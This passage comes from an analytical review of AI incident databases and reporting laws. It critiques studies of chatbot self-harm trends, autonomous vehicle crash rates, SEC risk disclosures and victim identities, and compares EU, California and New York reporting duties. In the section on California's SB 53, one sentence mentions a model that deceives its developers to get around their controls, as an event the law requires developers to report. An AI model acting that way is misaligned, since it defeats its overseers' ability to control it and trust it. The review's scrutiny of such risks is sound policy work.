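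| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | Fall of almost half |

The trajectory is therefore mitigating, with medium confidence. Each conversation became safer, but the number with a bad response grew.

To allow for error, the team then assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and drew thousands of random values within roughly those limits. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. The 58.6% is not the share of draws in which harm fell. By the paper's formulas, harm per conversation fell in about 82% of the draws and rose in about 14%. The team treated the gap between those two figures, a little under 70 points, as the part it could classify, and moved most of the rest to "unclassifiable".

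All of the fall in harm per conversation comes from OpenAI's figures for August 2025 onwards, and the team assumed that other chatbots improved at the same pace. Even if a third of the conversations in 2025 were with chatbots that hadn't improved at all, the share with an undesired response would still have fallen from 60% to about 42%. It would be a more serious problem if OpenAI's tests overstated how well its newer models behave in real conversations, because the whole estimate depends on those tests.

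The team's inputs imply about 130,000 conversations with undesired responses in both January 2024 and December 2025, because the fall from 60% to 8% cancelled out a sevenfold rise in users. On these assumptions, total harm rose until July 2025 and then dropped sharply, but someone who read only the annual totals would think it was still growing at the end of the year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

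### Where the framework gives no answer

The paper's appendix applies the framework to four more questions, and only one of them gets a trajectory.

| Question | Evidence on harm | Evidence on exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of autonomous vehicles in the US | 537 in 2024; 1,021 in 2025 | About 57 million miles, then 187 million | Mitigating (91%) |
| AI-enabled breaches of large financial firms | Recorded breaches fell at large firms but rose across the sector | No count of attempted attacks | Unclassifiable |
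| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition | A few documented cases a year | Share of police forces using the technology, extrapolated from 2020 | Unclassifiable |
| Losses to deepfake investment scams in the US | Investment fraud complaints rose from about 48,000 to 73,000 | No count of people targeted | Unclassifiable |

The vehicle case is the strongest because companies must report the crashes. The crash rate fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled. The 2025 mileage is less certain because the team had to estimate it from figures for Waymo, the largest operator. The team averaged two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either one alone would give a rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, both below the earlier 9.4.

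The framework is weakest for deliberate misuse. Companies can count miles and conversations, but attackers don't publish how many attacks they attempt, and victims may not notice the failed ones. Without that number, an analyst can't tell whether attacks have become more effective or just more common.

### Does reporting bias stay stable?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out. If a database records 1% of harms in each of two years, twice as many records in the second year means twice as many harms. But if the recording rate rises from 1% to 2%, the number of records doubles even if the number of harms stays the same.

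The self-harm case is a rough test of this assumption. The team estimated that harmful responses rose 1.7-fold, while fully matching records in AIID rose sixfold, from 2 to 12. If both figures are right, the recording rate rose about 3.6-fold, from one record per 1.2 million harmful responses to one per 330,000. If we count only the records about individuals, which rose from 2 to 6, the recording rate still rose 1.8-fold.

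These counts are too small to establish whether AIID's recording rate changed. If the rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 2 and 6 about 37% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 2 and 12 about 6% of the time. Some of the 12 records also concern safety tests and company statistics, which are not samples of users' conversations.

Other changes also give reason to doubt that the rate was stable. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits followed in November. After that publicity, a bereaved family was probably more likely to check a relative's chat history, and a reporter more likely to cover what they found. AIID was also relying more on one person's searches to find incidents. All of these changes would affect 2025 more than 2024.

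The mitigating result still holds despite this problem because the team used AIID's records only as a lower bound, not to estimate harm, and 12 records make no practical difference to an estimate of 4 million. The result depends instead on whether OpenAI measured its models' responses consistently.

The assumption matters more for the scam question, where the evidence on harm is a count of complaints. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose by about half between 2024 and 2025. If the share of victims who complain had risen from 4.8% to 7.3%, that alone would explain the increase. The 4.8% comes from surveys that ended in 2017, so nobody knows what the share was in either year.

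For any trend, analysts can calculate in the same way how much the recording rate would have to change to explain all of it. To explain the whole fall in the crash rate for automated vehicles, the share of crashes that companies reported would have to have fallen by about 42% from 2024 to 2025, despite their legal duty to report them. AIM's monthly count rose from 92 to 324, which would require a 3.5-fold rise in the recording rate if exposure and danger had stayed the same. Since the use of AI grew rapidly over those years, a much smaller rise in the recording rate would be enough.

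## What researchers, companies and regulators conclude from the records

A researcher may use incident data to find out which harms companies ignore, and a regulator may use it to decide where to look first. Uses like these don't require an exact rate of harm, but the conclusions can still depend on how curators selected, divided or labelled the records.

### Harms that companies don't mention to investors

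Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these disclosures cover the harms AI systems cause to other people.

One study combined AIID, AIAAIC and AIM records up to September 2026. Language models screened out AIM entries without actual harm and grouped duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents. An SEC-registered company had provided or deployed the system in 2,230 of them, and in 1,901 of those cases the company had suitable filings from both before and after the incident. The models labelled the incidents and the filings with the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. An incident counted as disclosed if the company's filings mentioned the incident's subdomain.

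For half of the incidents (950), the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of "social system harms", which include disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power. The team concludes that filings record risks to companies rather than harms to other people.

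This result depends partly on the choice of 24 categories. The team repeated the comparison with MIT's seven broader domains, and then counted a mention of any AI harm as a match.

| Categories used for matching | All incidents undisclosed | System failures undisclosed | Social system harms undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 subdomains | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| 7 domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

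Companies disclose social system harms less often at every level of categorization, but the gap between the two types of harm shrinks from 65 percentage points to 25 and then 13. Allmendinger and colleagues defend the finer categories because, with only seven, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as a warning about damage to the whole information ecosystem. That is a good reason to prefer 24 categories, but the result then depends on how difficult cases are labeled. A political deepfake, for example, might reasonably be labeled as disinformation, where 97% of incidents are undisclosed, or as fraud and manipulation, where 42% are.

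A further test supports the team's conclusion. Companies that disclose many kinds of risk will match some incidents by chance, so the team shuffled the subdomains among each company's incidents from the same year. After shuffling, 29% of social system harms matched an earlier disclosure, compared with 1% in the real data.

The team also checked 94 incidents that it had counted as disclosed both before and after. In 89 of them, the matching passage described the kind of harm that occurred, though almost half of these passages were general statements about the company's AI. The check can't detect relevant warnings that the models missed by classifying them under a neighbouring subdomain.

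The undisclosed share depends more on the period chosen than on how individual incidents are dated. It fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, so the overall figure of 50% poorly describes what companies do now. Social system harms are the exception, at 99% before 2024 and 96% since. Using the databases' dates for every incident, instead of the date when harm began, lowers the overall figure only to 47%. The two dates differ for the Instagram takeovers, for example, which AIID dates to 31 May 2026 and Allmendinger and colleagues date to 17 April.

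Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents. The sample leaves out OpenAI, a private company linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The team acknowledges this gap and the bias of press coverage. It also cautions that it observed only disclosures, so it can't tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company nothing or the company failed to mention the cost. A missing disclosure is not evidence that a company broke the law.

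### Which victims appear in the records

In *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) used a language model to analyse 5,300 reports on 1,200 AIID incidents, and identified 1,513 harmed subjects and their identity categories with 98% accuracy. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. Harm was up to three times greater for adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites. The researchers argue that risk assessments should consider such combinations of identities instead of one identity at a time.

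The 98% measures how accurately the model read the reports, not whether the people in them are typical of those whom AI harms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a database names 1,000 harmed people, of whom 100 are adolescents and 300 are female. If age and sex were unrelated, about 30 of the 1,000 would be adolescent girls. If 90 are, the combination is three times as common as expected. But much of that excess could exist because newspapers took a special interest in deepfakes of schoolgirls, even if boys of the same age were harmed just as often in other ways.

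This problem is especially likely to affect the finding about political elites. News outlets almost anywhere would report a deepfake of a government minister, but a similar fake of a shop assistant may never reach a reporter. AIID's editors can increase the difference by searching for manipulated media around elections.

The unit of counting could also change the results. In the disclosure study, which uses the same concept, a harmed subject can be a person, a group, an organisation or society. If 20 girls at one school are recorded as one group and six politicians are recorded separately, the politicians will affect the results more than the girls.

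The argument for considering combinations needs only clear examples, such as the fake images of schoolgirls in Almendralejo, so it would hold even if different incidents were selected. The threefold figure and the ranking of identities might change with a different selection. In the disclosure study, Bogucka, Quercia and their colleagues warn that incident databases probably under-record harm to less visible groups.

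### What counts as a response

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka asked who responds after an AI system causes harm. They downloaded 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from AIID in March 2025. AIID's editors had tagged 163 of those reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses.

The researchers conclude that being able to identify who is responsible for an incident doesn't necessarily lead to more accountability. Part of their evidence is that incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, made up only 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a tagged response.

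This comparison depends on what the tag means. AIID defines a response as an official public statement from an entity allegedly responsible for the AI system. Under that definition, an incident in which nobody knows who was responsible can't have a response, so the 29% would fall to zero. The researchers noticed the problem themselves and found that 97% of the tagged responses did not meet AIID's definition. Editors had also tagged reactions from victims, legislators and others, along with comments that journalists had obtained from companies. Only five reports were official statements that the company had volunteered. (The paper gives the total as 64 at this point, but 97% fits only 163.)

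The work is stronger as a study of how society reacts. One incident, involving fake nude images of students in Westfield, New Jersey, has 21 tagged responses, which trace the actions of parents, the school, police and politicians. The tags are weak evidence about whether companies are held responsible for harm. Editors began tagging responses only in 2023, which probably favoured newer kinds of incident such as deepfakes.

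The share of AIID incidents with a response depends heavily on how a response is defined. In this study, about 5% of incidents had a tagged response. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to look for 32 types of response and found at least one in 95% of AIID entries.

Richards, Benn and Zilka state that AIID is not representative and avoid making claims about all AI incidents. They also decided against using the number of reports to measure public interest. One prolific submitter had told them about ending searches for articles when new ones added nothing or time ran out.

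### Treating AIM as a complete record

*Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026), from Fordham University's business school, describes AIM as a "comprehensive and internationally curated repository". Its three authors analysed the text of 3,494 AIM records from January 2014 to October 2024. They collected the records a month before the OECD replaced AIM's definition, model and categories, so their data came from the old classifier.

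The paper reports that incidents rose 4.6-fold after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but its figures don't agree. Its monthly rates, 12.0 before the release and 95.9 after, imply an eightfold rise. It counts 2,206 incidents after the release, but its yearly totals are 892 for 2023 and 198 for January to October 2024, so the remaining 1,116 would all have to date from December 2022. The yearly totals also imply a fall from about 74 incidents a month in 2023 to 20 in 2024, although the paper describes a "sustained elevated reporting rate".

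The paper therefore can't establish how large the rise was. The evidence that there was a rise is stronger, because the OECD's later series also increased, but the OECD itself treats AIM's data as media coverage.

The Fordham team also looked for categories that regulators could rely on. It used four methods to group records with similar wording. The methods agreed on 84% to 89% of autonomous vehicle incidents but only 66% to 68% of facial recognition incidents. The team recommends categories with more than 80% agreement for standard regulatory use.

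All four methods used the same summaries, so their agreement is not independent evidence. It mainly shows that summaries of car crashes share distinctive words, such as "Tesla", "autopilot" and "crash". A welfare algorithm and a hiring algorithm can discriminate in the same way even if the summaries describing them share few words. One method put 80% of the records into a single general group.

Because incidents are concentrated in certain sectors, the team argues for sector-specific rules, including simulation tests for autonomous vehicles and audit trails for hiring software. Those rules may be sensible, but a sector's share of AIM records doesn't establish that it should take priority, and a different news source or classifier could change that share. The team acknowledges the bias towards large companies and wealthy countries, and says it can't prove that ChatGPT's release caused the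 rise.

### How the same incidents can return as new evidence

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, built a taxonomy from 499 incidents. That taxonomy is now part of a loop that begins and ends with AIID:

1. Li and colleagues combined AIID and AIAAIC, then selected by hand the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out AIM because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader.
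2. They based their harm categories partly on AIAAIC's taxonomy, and used MIT's causal taxonomy to think of additional ways in which systems fail.
3. In December 2025, the MIT team added their taxonomy to the AI Risk Repository.
4. A language model uses the repository's categories to label AIID incidents, as Mylius describes. The page MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of classified incidents at 1,600, which probably include many of the original 499.

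The loop appears to have added rows without changing any category. The MIT AI Risk Repository announcement for December 2025 mentions no new subdomain, and Allmendinger and colleagues were still using 24 subdomains in late 2026. Li and colleagues did identify one harm they had not found in earlier work, "overburdening ecosystems", in which AI-generated material floods a service meant for people, such as a magazine's submissions page. If MIT had made this a subdomain, the loop could have changed the labels on AIID incidents.

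Few rows are involved, too. Li and colleagues list 41 harms in 12 categories and 14 types of failure in four categories. Even if all 71 of these headings became rows, they would be only about 4% of the repository's 1,725 risks. The same update added a taxonomy from the research organisation MITRE, based on 135 chatbot incidents, some of which may be the same events.

The larger danger is that people will cite overlapping sources as independent evidence. A policy paper could cite AIID, Li and colleagues, and the MIT repository as three sources showing that deepfake abuse is an important risk, when all three might lead back to the same news stories. To check, a reader has to find out where each source's cases came from.

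The choice of incidents also strongly affected Li and colleagues' findings. Malicious use contributed to 198 of their 499 incidents (40%), and most incidents harmed people who had not used the system themselves. They contrast this with Velázquez and colleagues' study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most harm was not malicious and fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible, but the methods also differed. Velázquez and colleagues classified incidents with language models, while Li and colleagues did so by hand and assumed the worst case when the outcome was unclear. Anyone using either study to decide between controlling misuse and protecting users should first check which systems it covers.

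### How companies and policymakers use the repositories

The OECD says AIM offers "valuable insights into the types, frequency, and impact of AI-related harms". News reports can reveal types of harm that officials had not considered, but they are weak evidence of frequency.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative names several users of its work, mostly in testimonials on its own website. In the most specific one, the head of AI at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, says that the repository gave the company a "structured starting point" for its own risk taxonomy, and that MIT's separate taxonomy of mitigations influenced how it organised its controls. A vice president at the defence contractor Leidos calls the repository a key anchor for his governance work. The Partnership on AI, which helped build AIID, uses MIT's categories to map real incidents and track patterns.

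Credo AI's account describes a real influence on a product. If the repository lacked a category, Credo AI's taxonomy might lack it too, and so might its customers' risk assessments. The number of rows in each category would matter much less. The initiative also says that the 2025 and 2026 International AI Safety Reports cite its work, but a citation can illustrate a point that the authors would have made anyway.

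Policy researchers can also use incidents without relying on counts. In Hoffmann's report on six mechanisms of harm, CSET argues that no single approach to prevention will be enough, and that working only on AI models could neglect failures of human oversight. This advice is based on good examples of each mechanism, so it would still hold if the mechanisms appeared more or less often in AIID.

None of these accounts shows that a company or government set a priority or wrote a rule because of a particular curation choice. Such cases may exist without being visible, since organisations rarely publish the reasoning behind their risk rankings. A researcher at the MIT initiative is leading what it describes as the first field-wide study of how people use AI incident data, which may provide better evidence.

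### What the reporting laws require

Official reporting could give regulators information that the press can't get, but the laws cover far fewer events than the public databases do.

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | No duty to publish reports |
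| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No duty to publish reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | 72 hours | No duty to publish individual reports |
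| OECD common reporting framework | Nobody is obliged to | Each country decides | None | Each country decides |
| AIID | Anyone who chooses to | Alleged harm or near harm | None | The record and its sources |

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the rules for high-risk systems to determine which systems are high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

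The EU defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD's definition of an incident is similar but sets a lower threshold for several of these harms. AIID would also include cases of brief damage to a reputation or an attempted fraud that a bank clerk stopped.

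California's definition, in SB 53, is much narrower. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, if this causes death or injury. Even if no one is hurt, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The press would be unlikely to learn of such cases, so these reports could add more than any others SB 53 requires.

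California's definition would probably exclude the Instagram takeovers, Adam Raine's death and the Medicare breach. The takeovers and the breach caused no known injury, and a chatbot's harmful conversation with a user is not obviously a loss of control. A regulator with only SB 53 reports could therefore have no record of three of the best-known kinds of AI incident.

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, lists 29 criteria for describing an incident so that countries can collect compatible information. Shared fields would make official records easier to combine, but two countries' totals might still not be comparable if one required reports only after a death and the other accepted near misses.

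### What official reports would fix

Official reporting would help most with two of the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe, recording and disclosure. A legal duty can make companies keep logs and other internal evidence and share them with a regulator.

It would help less with detection. OpenAI, for example, took weeks to discover the Medicare breach. Harm would also remain hard to attribute when a customer combines a model with other software, because the model's developer may never hear about it.

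Official reports don't reach the public databases unless regulators publish them. Anonymised annual summaries would help show whether reports were increasing, but AIID's editors would not be able to match the incidents in them to existing records or remove duplicates.

Even a complete count of incidents would not give a rate of harm unless regulators also collected exposure data. A new law will create a break in the official series when it takes effect, because companies will start reporting events they previously kept private.

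### Mandatory, voluntary and combined reporting

One argument for mandatory reporting is that companies have volunteered little about incidents. AIID invited developers and deployers to submit accounts of incidents, but Richards, Benn and Zilka found only five official responses among 4,743 reports. In the disclosure study, fewer than 2% of the incidents appeared in companies' SEC filings, for which companies had to judge for themselves whether an event mattered to investors. A law that clearly defined when they must report would leave them less discretion.

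Mandatory disclosure can also change behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. Those records were public, so the result gives weaker support to AI laws that keep reports confidential.

Voluntary reporting works better than mandatory reporting for near misses and embarrassing mistakes. If every report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit, companies have a reason to interpret the definition of an incident narrowly and write down as little as possible. A confidential system, like NASA's for aviation, can offer some protection in return for detail. Li and colleagues report that MITRE is developing a confidential repository for AI incidents, and suggest that working with such institutions could make the data more representative. But nobody can use voluntary reports to estimate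 how often incidents happen, because companies choose what to report.

Mandatory and confidential reporting work best for different events, which is a good reason to combine them. Governments could require reports of deaths, serious injuries and major security failures, along with figures on how widely companies use the AI systems involved. A separate body could collect near misses in confidence and publish the lessons without naming the companies. This would cost more than a single reporting system, and the two bodies would need a common identifier for each event to avoid counting it twice.

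Even a combined system would miss many cases of deliberate misuse, because there may be no company to report them. Allmendinger and colleagues found 3,828 incidents involving malicious actors and misuse. The records for 1,706 of these (45%) listed no provider or deployer of the AI system. Information about those cases would still come mainly from victims, reporters and the editors of public databases.
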